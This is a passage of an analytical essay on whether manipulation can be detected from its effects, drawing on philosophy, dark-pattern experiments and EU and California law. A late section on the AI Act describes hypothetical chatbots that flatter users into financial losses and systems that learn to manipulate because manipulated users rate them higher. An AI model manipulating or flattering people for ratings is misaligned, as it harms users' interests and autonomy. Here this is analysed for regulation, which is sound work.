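The salesman case is a better objection, and defenders have two answers. They can say that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence, but an attempt requires an aim, so hiddenness would then be partly an internal condition. Or they can say that they are describing what it is to be manipulated, not what it is to act manipulatively. Klenk has some sympathy with the second answer, though he doubts that it is what defenders meant. The second answer suits an observer who wants an external condition, because whether the customer was manipulated can reasonably depend on what the customer noticed.

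### Influences that nobody notices

A proxy can also produce false positives. Klenk gives the example of a nurse who assists at an operation and influences the patient without his noticing, but doesn't manipulate him. This does little to undermine the definition, since the patient could easily find out who was in the operating theatre. Klenk also notes that defenders treat hiddenness as necessary for manipulation, so they need not say that everything hidden is manipulative.

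A harder case is an engineer at the news site who halves its page load time, hoping that people will read more. They do, and hardly any of them could say why. This influence is deliberate and hard for readers to discover, but few people would call it manipulation. Susser and colleagues can probably exclude it because their definition also mentions exploiting weaknesses in how people decide, and a faster page only removes a nuisance. But an inspector who looked only for hidden influences would report the engineer. To clear her, the inspector would have to decide what counts as a weakness, and information about what readers noticed would not settle that.

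*Strengthening the EU AI Act* asserts that more covertness will on average produce more manipulation. This may be true, but the paper does not compare how often hidden influences are manipulative with how often they are innocent. A great many are probably innocent, such as the lighting in a restaurant or the width of a supermarket aisle.

### Asking, predicting and inspecting

The simplest way to find out what people noticed is to ask them. But with some AI systems, nobody can check whether the answers are correct because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, even the designers do not fully understand what the system does. Asking can also prompt people to say yes, partly because of acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes.

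A control group helps correct for this. In an invented example, 45% of readers who went through the six screens say the design influenced them, but so do 30% of readers who saw one plain "Cancel" button. Only the 15-percentage-point difference is evidence that readers noticed something about the six screens. The interviewer should also start with an open question, such as what the reader remembers of the page, because asking about the grey link reveals that there was one. A control group cannot help with influences that people fail to report, like the position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study. If nobody mentions the link, readers may have missed it or thought it unimportant.

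Testers can avoid some of these problems by measuring how well people understand a system. Carroll and colleagues suggest treating failure to understand it as a proxy for covertness. Researchers who study tools for explaining AI models already measure understanding, for example by testing whether people can predict a model's behaviour. For the news site, a tester could show people two versions of the fifth screen, one with the grey link and one with a large blue button, and ask how many readers in a hundred would cancel from each. Someone who expects no difference does not understand what the colour does. To find out whether she could *easily* learn, the tester could give her five minutes with the site's help pages and then ask again.

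Such a test measures what people know about an influence in general, rather than whether they are aware of it at the time. Zaire would get full marks, but a less expert person who knew that the advertisements were influencing her might fail. People would also fail when the influence is innocent, since few readers could predict how much more they would read if pages loaded faster.

An inspector can examine the design without studying readers. She can record whether the page mentions a way to cancel, how large and how pale the link is, and how far a reader must scroll to reach it. Two inspectors should get the same results. They still need a standard for how visible the link must be, and Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, describe one from a 2011 House of Lords report, which accepted that governments need not announce every nudge as long as a perceptive person could discern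 it. This standard is easier to apply than a test of what each individual noticed, but an inspector looking for tricks is likely to be more perceptive than a distracted subscriber trying to cancel.

Inspection works least well when everyone sees something different. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that it no longer makes sense to ask how a typical reasonable person would respond to an advertisement if a firm has aimed it at one individual at a particular time of day. Firms may produce more versions than they can monitor or later recover. An inspector who visited such a firm's site would see only the version the software chose for her.

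### Telling people about a default

If a nudge works only because people don't notice it, telling them about it should stop it from working. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark", and the House of Lords report raised the concern that full disclosure might make nudges less effective. Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with hypothetical advance directives, forms on which people say what treatment they would want if they became too ill to express their wishes.

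The participants were alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*, with an average age of about 50. The paper gives their number as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another. Participants stated a general goal for their care and then made choices about five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. The form already had answers ticked, randomly assigned to favour either comfort or prolonging life. Some participants learned about these defaults before they filled in the form and others only afterwards. Everyone then filled it in again with nothing ticked.

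The defaults affected participants' choices about particular treatments but not their general goal, for which more than 75% chose comfort in every group. The table shows how often participants chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| When participants chose | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, before learning about the defaults | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
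| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Second form, after learning that the first had defaults | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

The warning reduced the gap by about two-fifths. The remaining effect was statistically significant for the average and for dialysis, but not for the other four treatments individually. The last row is perhaps more surprising, because the first form still affected these participants' choices even though they knew what had happened and had to enter every answer again.

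Loewenstein and colleagues consider this a conservative test. The warning explained that other participants were shown the opposite answers already ticked, so nobody had reason to take the default as expert advice. The participants were also unusually well educated, and earlier research had found larger default effects among people of lower socioeconomic status. But the answers did not affect anyone's treatment, and people may take more notice of a warning when something is at stake.

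The warning said that the form would have answers ticked and that participants could change them, but not that ticked answers tend to influence what people choose. A participant could have understood the warning and still not known that the default was affecting her.

Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) tested whether disclosing a default changes its effect. In their laboratory experiment, reported in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, a default amount increased people's contributions to reducing carbon emissions. They told some participants that the default might influence them, others what its purpose was, and others both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the default's effect. This suggests that the effect did not depend mainly on people's ignorance of how the default worked or what it was for, though the experiment could have missed a small difference.

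These results concern defaults and may not apply to other kinds of influence, though there is some similar evidence about advertising. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, cites research by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021) as showing that telling people an advertisement is personalised does not significantly alter their decisions.

### If an influence works as well when people know about it

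Suppose the news site adds a notice to its fifth screen: "We put the pause button here because many people who see it decide to stay." Suppose also that just as many readers stay as before. If manipulation is hidden influence, the screen may no longer be manipulative, even though the notice hasn't changed how many readers stay.

Whether this is a problem depends on why readers stay. Some may find that a pause suits them, in which case the button was probably harmless even when its purpose was unclear. Others may be so tired by the fifth screen that knowing about the button makes no difference. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Klenk quotes, finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertisers can manipulate people without deceiving them. The number of readers who stay is the same under both explanations, so it can't be used to tell which is correct.

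Disclosure experiments are more directly relevant under a definition by Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Strudler thinks it is sufficient for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Telling people about the chain is a way to test whether the change depends on their being unaware of it. In the experiment with advance directives, about 7 of the 17 percentage points seem to have depended on participants not being warned.

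If an influence had much less effect once people knew about it, that would be good but not conclusive evidence that it relied on their ignorance. People sometimes resist an influence simply because they feel it threatens their freedom to choose, which psychologists call reactance. Pupils who learn that the canteen has put the salad first for their health may take chips out of defiance, even though there was nothing sinister about the placement.

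If disclosing a design does not reduce its effect, non-transparency is a poor proxy for manipulation, because a firm has no commercial reason to hide it, whether or not the design is manipulative. An honest firm and a manipulative one might publish the same notice, and an inspector who cleared every firm with a notice would clear both.

### Transparency as a way of manipulating

A firm may also use disclosure to influence people. The philosopher Hao Wang argues this about the FICO score, which more than 90% of American lenders use to judge whether people are likely to repay a loan. The public can find out what kinds of data go into the score and where the data come from. Wang thinks that people who learn these rules, for instance that paying bills on time raises the score, begin to treat them as natural and necessary. They try to become the sort of borrower who scores well and stop asking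 whether the system is fair, which benefits lenders. Wang considers this manipulation because it exploits people's vulnerabilities.

Klenk agrees that transparency can be manipulative but rejects this explanation. He does not think that following norms is a vulnerability, since nearly all social life depends on it. He argues that any unfairness in the scoring system comes from the system, not from the information about it, and he doubts that people would be better off if it operated in secret.

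Klenk's own explanation relies on his indifference view, that manipulators do not choose their methods in order to reveal reasons. He considers an organisation that can explain its algorithm in writing or in short videos. It is manipulative if it picks videos to make users and researchers think well of it, but not if it picks them because people will understand them better. The organisation might sincerely believe in both cases that it ought to be transparent, but for Klenk, whether it manipulates depends on why it chose that method of being transparent.

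As with the site whose clear pages sell well, this probably counts too much as manipulation, since Klenk includes firms that publish information simply to comply with a regulation. But whether or not he is right, firms can choose which true things to disclose, and how, for the effect on their audience. Something similar happened in the experiments on conflicts of interest, where disclosure led some advisers to exaggerate more.

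The news site could do this with a sentence on its first cancellation screen: "Before you go, we'll show you a few things to consider." The sentence is true and tells readers what to expect. It may also make them more patient, so more of them stay long enough to see the half-price offer. Determining whether the managers wrote it to inform readers or to keep them there would require finding out what other wordings they tried and why they rejected them.

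## Whether a violation of autonomy can be observed

A reader who stays for the half-price offer may or may not be deciding for her own reasons, whatever the managers meant by that sentence. A violation of autonomy is an external condition, but much of it lies inside the target, who may not notice it. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". An inspector can count a reader's options from a screenshot, but would need to know what autonomy is before inspecting how she reached a decision, and philosophers disagree about what autonomy is.

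### What an observer would have to look for

Suppose a reader opens the cancellation page intending to leave, gets as far as the fifth screen and presses the pause button.

On one view, the reader acts autonomously if she endorses the desire that moves her. Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, calls such theories "internalist" because they make autonomy depend only on how a person's attitudes fit together. In Harry Frankfurt's version, people have desires about their desires. The reader may want to be finished with the screens and also want not to spend money out of tedium. If she presses the button out of tedium, she acts on a desire she rejects, so she does not act autonomously. Someone could find this out by asking her, preferably straight away.

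A violation of autonomy can be hard to observe because an influence can also change what a person endorses. Gorin imagines subliminal messages that make a woman want to slap her friend and also want to be the kind of person who wants to. Her attitudes fit together, so an internalist has to call the slap autonomous. *Much Ado About Truth* (Martin and Strudler 2012) describes a dog lover whose wife, a neuroscientist, secretly implants desires that lead him to give his schnauzer to the pound. He does it wholeheartedly, and an interviewer would find nothing wrong. Martin and Strudler think if he learned where the desires came from, he should feel alienated from them and unsure which choice was really his.

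An interviewer could therefore explain to people how they came to want something before asking whether they endorse it. John Christman's theory, which Gorin quotes, has a similar condition. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her self-reflection must also be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception. A researcher could play the reader a recording of her session, explain what each screen tends to do, and ask if she minds having decided that way.

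Gorin objects that whether the reader minds being worn down depends on her other attitudes, which someone may also have manipulated. This is a serious problem for the theory, but often a smaller one in practice. Six screens are unlikely to have changed those attitudes. A researcher would have more reason to worry about a platform the reader had used every day for ten years.

Autonomy might instead consist in responding to reasons. On this view, the reader's decision is autonomous if she would have decided differently given sufficiently different reasons, such as a subscription price four times as high. A firm can show different prices to different groups, though it can't send the same reader through the screens twice without her remembering the first time. If as many readers stay at $40 a month as at $10, most of those who stay are probably not responding to the price, though they may be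 responding to something else.

According to the encyclopedia, Noggle's recent "Mistake Account" holds that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. A researcher could also measure this by asking readers what they think they should do, both before the first screen and after the last, and counting those who stayed even though they said both times that they should leave. The second answer is needed to exclude people who changed their minds. But asking beforehand may strengthen some readers' resolve, so the researcher would probably underestimate the effect of the screens.

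If autonomy is freedom from other people's control, an observer must find out whether anyone was steering the reader, and perhaps what they would have done if she had resisted. If the six screens came from merged billing systems, they may not have been a form of control, however tired readers became. On this definition the condition is not fully external, so an investigator who hoped to avoid questions about the firm would have to ask them.

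### Whether manipulated people still choose for themselves

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy. According to the encyclopedia, she argues that manipulation doesn't take away the target's ability to choose, and usually relies on the target making a choice. She also argues that an autonomous person wouldn't always reject manipulation, because it is a pervasive part of human life and often benign. Her main example is romantic love, which may require some manipulation.

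Martin and Strudler reconstruct the first part as an argument about deception. People act autonomously if they make the choice they see as justified in the circumstances. Deception doesn't prevent this, so it doesn't undermine their autonomy. If the same is true of manipulation, an investigator who looked for violations of autonomy would find none in most ordinary cases, so the condition would be useless as a proxy.

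In a passage that Gorin quotes, Buss accepts that manipulation can prevent someone from "governing herself with an accurate understanding of her situation". Many people would call this a loss of autonomy, so the dispute is partly about what "autonomy" means. An investigator could test readers' understanding of their situation without settling what the word means.

Martin and Strudler reply to Buss with a story she also discusses, Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*. Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by deceiving her about his feelings and plans, and then abandons her. She believes she has committed herself freely, but the man she chose does not exist. Martin and Strudler conclude that the deeper a person's factual error, the less her choice expresses her autonomy, unless the error is her own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. Columbus knew he might be wrong about reaching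 India, so his decision to sail was still autonomous. They add that Cordelia entrusted part of her decision to Johannes, and that he compromised her autonomy by betraying that trust.

Martin and Strudler's argument is persuasive about Cordelia, but their principle would be an unreliable guide to manipulation. It also applies to innocent errors. They imagine a brain in a vat that "chooses" pancakes every morning, and think the choice is less than fully autonomous even if the person fell into the vat by accident. A mistyped cancellation deadline would therefore reduce readers' autonomy as much as a deliberately false one. The principle also depends on who is at fault for the error. If a reader misses the grey link because she is skimming, the error may be her fault, and her autonomy would then be intact even if the designers were counting on her to skim. The argument from trust fits the typing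 error better, since nobody betrayed the readers, but it doesn't explain the case of someone who sees every option and gives up from exhaustion.

The encyclopedia suggests a reply that covers more cases. Autonomy could include the ability to achieve ends one has autonomously chosen. The reader who misses the link still has her own values and can reason, but she fails to do what she decided to do. A researcher can observe this fairly easily by recording what people set out to do and whether they managed it. But a broken link would also stop her, and nobody thinks broken links are manipulative.

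Defenders of autonomy can reply to the romantic examples that manipulation that lovers would accept is not wrongful. That may save autonomy as an explanation of why manipulation is wrong, but it does not help an observer identify manipulation, wrongful or not. If the lovers' autonomy is intact, a test for violations of autonomy will miss the manipulation between them.

### When the target reasons well

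Gorin goes further than Buss, arguing that manipulation can leave a person autonomous on any plausible theory of autonomy, and that it need not bypass or subvert the person's ability to reason. In one of his examples, a cafeteria manager puts the most profitable dishes at the front of the line because people tend to take what they see first. Gorin thinks the manager manipulates at least some customers without undermining anyone's autonomy. This example is weaker than some of his others, because someone who thinks the customers choose their lunch autonomously may also doubt that the manager manipulates them.

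In a more difficult case, Jacques firmly believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. After reflecting on them, Jacques is convinced and takes his own life. James has not lied, stirred up a misleading emotion or exploited a bias.

One possible reply, using Klenk's distinction between acting manipulatively and being manipulated, is that James acted manipulatively but Jacques was not manipulated, because Jacques reached the conclusion through his own reasoning. If so, a violation of autonomy could still be a sign that someone has been manipulated, but checking for one would not reveal that James acted manipulatively. Gorin considers a different reply, that the purpose of reasoning is to lead people to what they really have reason to do, whatever they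 already believe. On this view, Jacques's reasoning may have failed, but an observer could establish this only by deciding whether Jacques had good reason to go on living.

Gorin answers this second reply with another example. Someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To gain your trust, he spends that time giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and easily checked facts. The beliefs you form are the ones you would have if you were fully informed and rational. Gorin thinks that if you later read about the plot in his journal, you could reasonably say he had been manipulating you throughout.

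A critic might answer that the good advice was only preparation, and that the manipulation began with the lie. This is less plausible if the plotter dies after six weeks. You might still feel that he had been manipulating you, although nothing had yet gone wrong with your beliefs or decisions. The evidence that he was manipulating you is in the journal, and someone who studied only you during those six weeks, however carefully, would have found no violation of autonomy.

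Such cases show that using autonomy violation as a proxy for manipulation can produce false negatives, but not how often. Many of Gorin's other examples involve interference with someone's reasoning. In one, officials frighten the public before proposing a law that will increase their own power. In another, somebody triggers a companion's compulsion to check the stove so that they will miss a play. Long plots that consist entirely of good advice are probably rare, and a proxy that misses them can still be useful.

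### Keeping someone to her own decision

Manipulation may even support a person's autonomy. According to the encyclopedia, when Irving manipulates Tonya into not returning to her abusive partner, he seems to be helping her act on a choice she made autonomously more than undermining her autonomy.

Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only when it undermines autonomy could accept that Irving did nothing wrong. The encyclopedia calls another reply more plausible, that Irving briefly undermines Tonya's autonomy but increases it overall. When he exaggerates how harshly her friends will judge her, she stays away because of a false belief, even though she had good reasons of her own for leaving.

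If this is right, an observer's findings depend on when and what the observer asks. A year later, Tonya may say she is glad she stayed away. But the observer can find the impairment by asking what was on her mind that evening and checking whether her friends would really have rejected her. Surveys of later satisfaction will therefore tend to miss well-meaning manipulators, whom studies of how people decided are more likely to detect.

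The news site might try to use Irving's defence, arguing that some readers subscribed because they had resolved to read more serious journalism, and that a slow cancellation route may protect that resolution on a lazy evening. Such readers may well exist, but the site shows all six screens to everybody. If it wanted to help people keep their resolutions, it could ask new subscribers whether they would like cancelling to take longer.

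### Experiments with dark patterns

Experiments can show how much a design changes what people do. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, told a representative sample of Americans that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan. According to the abstract of an earlier version, which the website Deceptive Design reproduces, the groups differed only in what they had to do to decline:

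- The control group could simply accept or decline.
- The mild version recommended accepting and put the way to decline behind a button for other options. People who got that far had to choose a statement that they did not want to protect their data.
- The aggressive version added timed screens about identity theft and a confusingly worded final question.

*Dark Patterns*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports that participants thought their own money was at stake, but that the researchers charged nobody and explained the deception afterwards.

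In the control group, 11.3% accepted the plan, compared with 25.8% of those who saw mild dark patterns and 41.9% of those who saw aggressive ones. When the researchers used dark patterns, the price made little difference, even though some participants expected to pay about $9 a month after a free trial and others about $39. This is some evidence that people were not responding to price, an obvious reason to accept or refuse, though the free trial may have made the later price seem less important.

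A second experiment tested the designs separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it laborious to decline were especially effective, while urging people to act immediately did not increase acceptance. According to the law school's article, many participants signed up inadvertently. These inadvertent sign-ups are the clearest cases of impaired choice, and even Buss's argument does not cover them well, because someone who thinks she is declining a plan has not chosen to buy it.

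The behaviour of people who knew they were accepting is harder to interpret. Some may have given up, and others may have learned something from the screens about identity theft and decided they wanted the plan. The experiment measured what people did, which fits either explanation.

Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, reduced this uncertainty by giving people a goal. They were testing the claim that motivated consumers can protect themselves, which sceptics use to argue against regulation. Participants chose privacy settings for a video-streaming site, and the researchers asked some of them to protect their privacy as much as possible. Several dark patterns, including obstruction and preselected options, still led people who understood this goal to give up information. The researchers could recognise these failures without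 guessing at participants' preferences because they knew what the participants were trying to do. But the participants may have cared less about an assigned goal than about one of their own.

### From a group to a person

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people to see either a neutral offer, which 10% accept, or one that looks manipulative, which 25% accept. Because the assignment is random, about 10% of the people who saw the second offer would have accepted the neutral one if they had seen it instead. So of every 25 people who accepted the second offer, at most 10 would also have accepted the neutral one, and at least 15, or 60%, would have declined it.

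The figure is exactly 60% only if the second design put nobody off. Some people may find that design so irritating that they refuse an offer they would otherwise have accepted. The table shows how this changes the result per 100 people, assuming 25 accept the second offer in each case.

| What people would do | Design puts nobody off | Puts 3 people off | Puts 10 people off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept either offer | 10 | 7 | 0 |
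| Accept only the manipulative-looking offer | 15 | 18 | 25 |
| Accept only the neutral offer | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Decline both | 75 | 72 | 65 |
| Share of the 25 who would have declined the neutral offer | 60% | 72% | 100% |

The same calculation for the first experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz shows that at least 56% of those who accepted the mild version, and at least 73% of those who accepted the aggressive one, would have declined if they had been in the control group. These figures do not account for sampling error. The true share for the aggressive version may be higher, because it provoked a backlash that could have made some people decline.

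None of this reveals *which* people would have declined. A researcher can say that the design probably made the difference for a person picked at random from the 25, but knowing more about that person can change the estimate. Suppose half the people used phones and half used computers, and 10% of each group would accept the neutral offer. If 35% of phone users and 15% of computer users accept the second offer, the overall acceptance rate is still 25%. But at least 71% of the phone users who accepted would have declined the neutral offer, compared with at least 33% of the computer users who accepted. Even these figures are averages over people who differ in other ways.

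The rise in acceptance does not by itself show that the design violated anyone's autonomy. A clear, accurate explanation of what the plan covers might also raise acceptance from 10% to 25%. At least 60% of those who accepted would then have declined without the explanation, but they might have been deciding for their own reasons more than before. The design can also violate the autonomy of people who would have accepted either offer, by changing how they decide. For example, someone who would have bought the plan after thinking it over may buy it from the manipulative page because she is confused.

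### Regret and later endorsement

Researchers can also ask people afterwards whether they are happy with what they did. The answers mean little without a comparison, because people regret some of their free choices. In the invented trial at the news site, 400 of 1,000 readers stayed after six screens and 150 of 1,000 after two. Suppose that three months later, 30% of the first group (120 readers) and 20% of the second (30 readers) regret staying. Assume also that the longer route drove nobody away, and that the 150 or so readers who would have stayed on either route regret it equally often on both. Then 90 of the 250 readers who stayed only because of the longer route, or 36%, regret staying.

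The lack of regret among the other 64% does not show that the screens respected their autonomy. Some may have no regrets only because they forgot that they were still paying. Others may be defending the decision because it is now theirs, as participants in the choice-blindness experiments defended faces they had not chosen. Tonya would say that she was glad. Conversely, some of the 90 may have decided freely to stay and regretted it only when the paper dropped its crossword.

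A better survey would ask readers separately whether they are glad they stayed and whether they object to how the site kept them. The second question is closer to Christman's condition, but readers can answer it only if someone tells them what the site did, and their answers would depend heavily on that description. More readers would probably object if told that the site had worn them down than if told that it had given them time to reconsider. Tarsney's test, which compares people's behaviour with what they would endorse if better informed, would need equally careful wording.

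### What people would have come to want anyway

Some influences change what people want over months, so an observer can't judge them by checking whether a single decision matched a person's existing preferences. The observer has to estimate how those preferences would have changed without the influence. Carroll and colleagues call changes that would have happened anyway "natural shifts", and discuss earlier work by Carroll and others that tried to approximate the absence of a recommendation system. In a related proposal by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, designers specify how beliefs, moods and other sensitive parts of a person's state would naturally vary, and can then train a system so that it has no incentive to change them.

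For example, suppose the share of the news site's readers who prefer crime stories rises from 20% to 35% in a year when software chooses the front page. Among randomly chosen readers whose front page lists stories in order of publication, the share rises to 30%. The software then accounts for only 5 points of the increase, not the 15 we would attribute to it by comparing the beginning and end of the year. The other 10 may be due to a famous trial that everyone was following.

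Listing stories in order of publication also influences readers, because it favours whatever the paper publishes most often. A front page chosen by editors, or no news site at all, might have given a different baseline, and it is not obvious which of these does not affect readers' preferences. If nearly everybody uses a platform, there may be no unaffected group to study, because people who avoid it still talk to friends who use it.

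Even a reliable baseline would show only that the software had changed people's preferences, not whether the change was bad for them. If a reader starts to prefer crime stories because the software has shown her excellent reporting on the courts, her preferences have shifted further than they naturally would have, but she may have no complaint.

### Choices that observers disapprove of

An observer who cannot see how people decide may judge by what they choose instead. *Phishing for Phools*, by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, describes many sales practices as manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Skwire thinks Akerlof and Shiller infer manipulation from choices that seem irrational to them, and she detects "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer". The encyclopedia adds that it would be unjust to use the value of autonomy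 to dismiss the autonomous choices of people whose needs we don't understand.

Arnold Kling makes a similar objection in Econlib's *Phools and Their Money*. Akerlof and Shiller's book begins with Cinnabon, a chain of shops that attracts customers with the smell of its cinnamon rolls. Kling observes that most people walk past without buying one, and that Akerlof and Shiller have not shown that those who do buy would rather not. They expected to be accused of condescension. According to Cass Sunstein in The New York Review of Books, they answer that people's bad decisions produce outcomes that no one could possibly want. That answer is reasonable for a financial crisis but not for cinnamon rolls, which many people do want.

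Randomised experiments offer some protection against this mistake, because they compare people's choices under one design with similar people's choices under another. Luguri and Strahilevitz call the identity-theft plan "dubious", but their results do not depend on that opinion. Even if the plan is worthless, the experiment gives no reason to think that the 11.3% who accepted it in the control group were manipulated.

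Less educated participants were also more susceptible to the mild dark patterns, meaning that the mild design changed their choices more. This does not show that they make worse choices in general, and the evidence would have been the same if the plan had been a bargain.

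## Legal rules and AI tests that do without intent

Legislators have written rules against manipulative designs, and authorities can enforce these rules without showing intent. Financial regulators have had similar rules for years, and researchers who test language models mostly leave intent aside too. In practice, intent still tends to matter as evidence, in the defence, or in setting the fine.

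### What an authority has to show

Three rules now in force take this approach. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms, a California regulation covers how businesses ask for privacy choices, and Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some AI systems.

| Rule | What an authority must show | Role of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | The interface deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to decide freely and with information | The article does not mention it |
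| California regulation, section 7004(c) | The interface substantially impairs autonomy, decision-making or choice | One factor among others |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique; this materially distorts behaviour, or aims to; significant harm results or is reasonably likely | An aim to distort is enough but not necessary |

None of the three requires a gain.

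The word "otherwise" in Article 25, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, means that regulators who can show that an interface impairs people's decisions don't have to settle whether to call it manipulation. *DSA Recital 67*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes dark patterns as impairing choice "either on purpose or in effect". One of its examples is a service that is much more cumbersome to cancel than to join.

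Article 25 would probably still not cover the news site, because the site publishes its own articles and is not a platform for other people's. It also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. But the main consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, doesn't require intent either. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice decided the case of a Hungarian customer who wanted to leave the cable company UPC and asked when his paid-up period ended. UPC gave him the wrong date, which cost him about €18. The court held that this was a misleading commercial practice, although it affected one customer and nobody at UPC had meant to mislead him. The court would very likely rule the same way on the mistyped cancellation deadline.

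California's rule addresses intent more explicitly. Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent* states that an interface is a dark pattern if it has the effect of substantially impairing users' choices, and that the business's intent is "not determinative" but is still a factor. The rule also covers a business that didn't mean to impair choice but knows its interface does and leaves it unchanged. Deliberate ignorance can count against a business too. Since what a firm knew could tip a close case, Michael Macko, an enforcement official at the state's privacy agency, simplifies a little when he says in a statement on the website Deceptive Patterns, "Dark patterns aren't about intent, they're about effect."

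The AI Act requires the most proof. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, an authority must establish all the conditions, plus a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm. The authority doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed if the technique is likely to change it. It normally considers how an average member of the targeted group would respond, but it can look at particular individuals if the system tailors its influence to each person.

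The consumer law that the European Commission takes as its model does not define the "average" consumer statistically, so no set percentage of people has to be misled. An experiment like the one on identity-theft plans would be good evidence, but an authority could act without one, and a firm could not clear itself merely by showing that most people resisted.

### "Purposefully manipulative" without a purpose

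The AI Act's wording is inconsistent about whether the ban on manipulation requires intent. The ban covers "purposefully manipulative" techniques, which suggests that somebody must mean to manipulate. But it applies if the technique has "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, which suggests that intent is unnecessary. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* attributes this inconsistency partly to the drafting. The original proposal dealt with subliminal techniques and with systems intended to change behaviour. Lawmakers then added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to cover effects as well as intentions.

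The two phrases can be reconciled, because people can use a technique on purpose without wanting all its results. Suppose a developer deliberately makes an investment chatbot flatter its users, hoping only that they will enjoy talking to it, and some become so confident that they lose their savings. The developer used flattery purposefully, even though the distortion was only an effect. On this reading, an authority would still have to prove intent to use the technique, but not intent to cause the distortion. This part of the ban would therefore not cover a chatbot that had learned to flatter without anyone wanting it to.

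The European Commission reads the Act more broadly. It includes techniques that "are designed or objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, and accepts that the system itself may deploy them. Its examples are a system that learns to manipulate from its training data and one that learns to do so because manipulated users give better ratings. But it excludes behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider took suitable precautions where significant harm was reasonably likely.

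This is a sensible way to stop developers from escaping the ban by not checking what their systems do. But authorities still have to separate objectively purposeful behaviour from incidental behaviour, which means asking why the system behaves as it does, much as Pepp, Sterken and colleagues do in their account of manipulation by function. If ratings rewarded the system's flattery, the flattery is clearly purposeful. If the system merely copied flattery from the internet, the flattery wasn't selected for its effect on users, so it is less clear why it should count as purposeful, though the European Commission includes it.

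*Recital 29*, in the preamble to the Act, leaves open whether a provider must intend to manipulate. Its clearest statement about intent is that the provider need not intend to cause significant *harm*, but someone can intend to manipulate without intending harm. The recital also warns that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee. That warning would be odd if intention were irrelevant. It makes more sense as a test of foreseeability, which is roughly how the guidelines use it. Foreseeability is still a question about the provider, though a less private one than what the provider wanted.

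The guidelines attach "purposefully" only to manipulative techniques, not to subliminal or deceptive ones. An authority that cannot show a purpose could therefore argue that the flattery was deceptive because it contained false statements. That argument would not help against a chatbot that wore people down with true statements. A court could also disagree with the guidelines, since they are not binding and, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

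Consumer law may soon change as well. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would ban dark patterns in online selling and make subscriptions easier to cancel. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, but keep the directive's general ban on unfair practices (Society for Computers & Law, *Digital Fairness Act*). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, find significant advances in the proposal but think parts of the text need clarifying. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*), and they may alter it considerably.

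### Intent as evidence of effect

The legal scholar Lauren Willis observes in *Deception by Design* (2020) that courts treat intent as important evidence of deception even where the law does not require it. Some courts formally presume deception from intent. In a 1986 dispute between the truck-rental companies U-Haul and Jartran, a US appeals court held that courts may presume that deliberately false comparative advertising deceived customers.

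This inference runs from intent to effects, the reverse of the outsider's. It is reasonable because firms know their customers, and a firm that pays for a misleading page probably expects it to work. A memo is also easier to understand than a dispute between statisticians about a survey.

Relying on internal memos to decide whether readers were confused favours firms that automate. Suppose two publishers use identical cancellation pages. One has a memo about exhausting readers, and the other let software choose the page. The second publisher may win its case although its readers were just as confused. To prevent this, a legislature that deletes the word "intent" from the statute must also say what evidence of effects is sufficient, or give the authority the power to obtain the firm's test results.

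Cass Sunstein's 2025 book *Manipulation* treats manipulation roughly as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. The definition is too loose to sort every flirtation and advertisement, but Sunstein thinks it can serve well enough as the basis of a legal right, because the law can begin with the worst cases, such as tricking people into paying for something they never knowingly agreed to. Courts already apply "negligence" and "good faith" without definitions that would satisfy philosophers.

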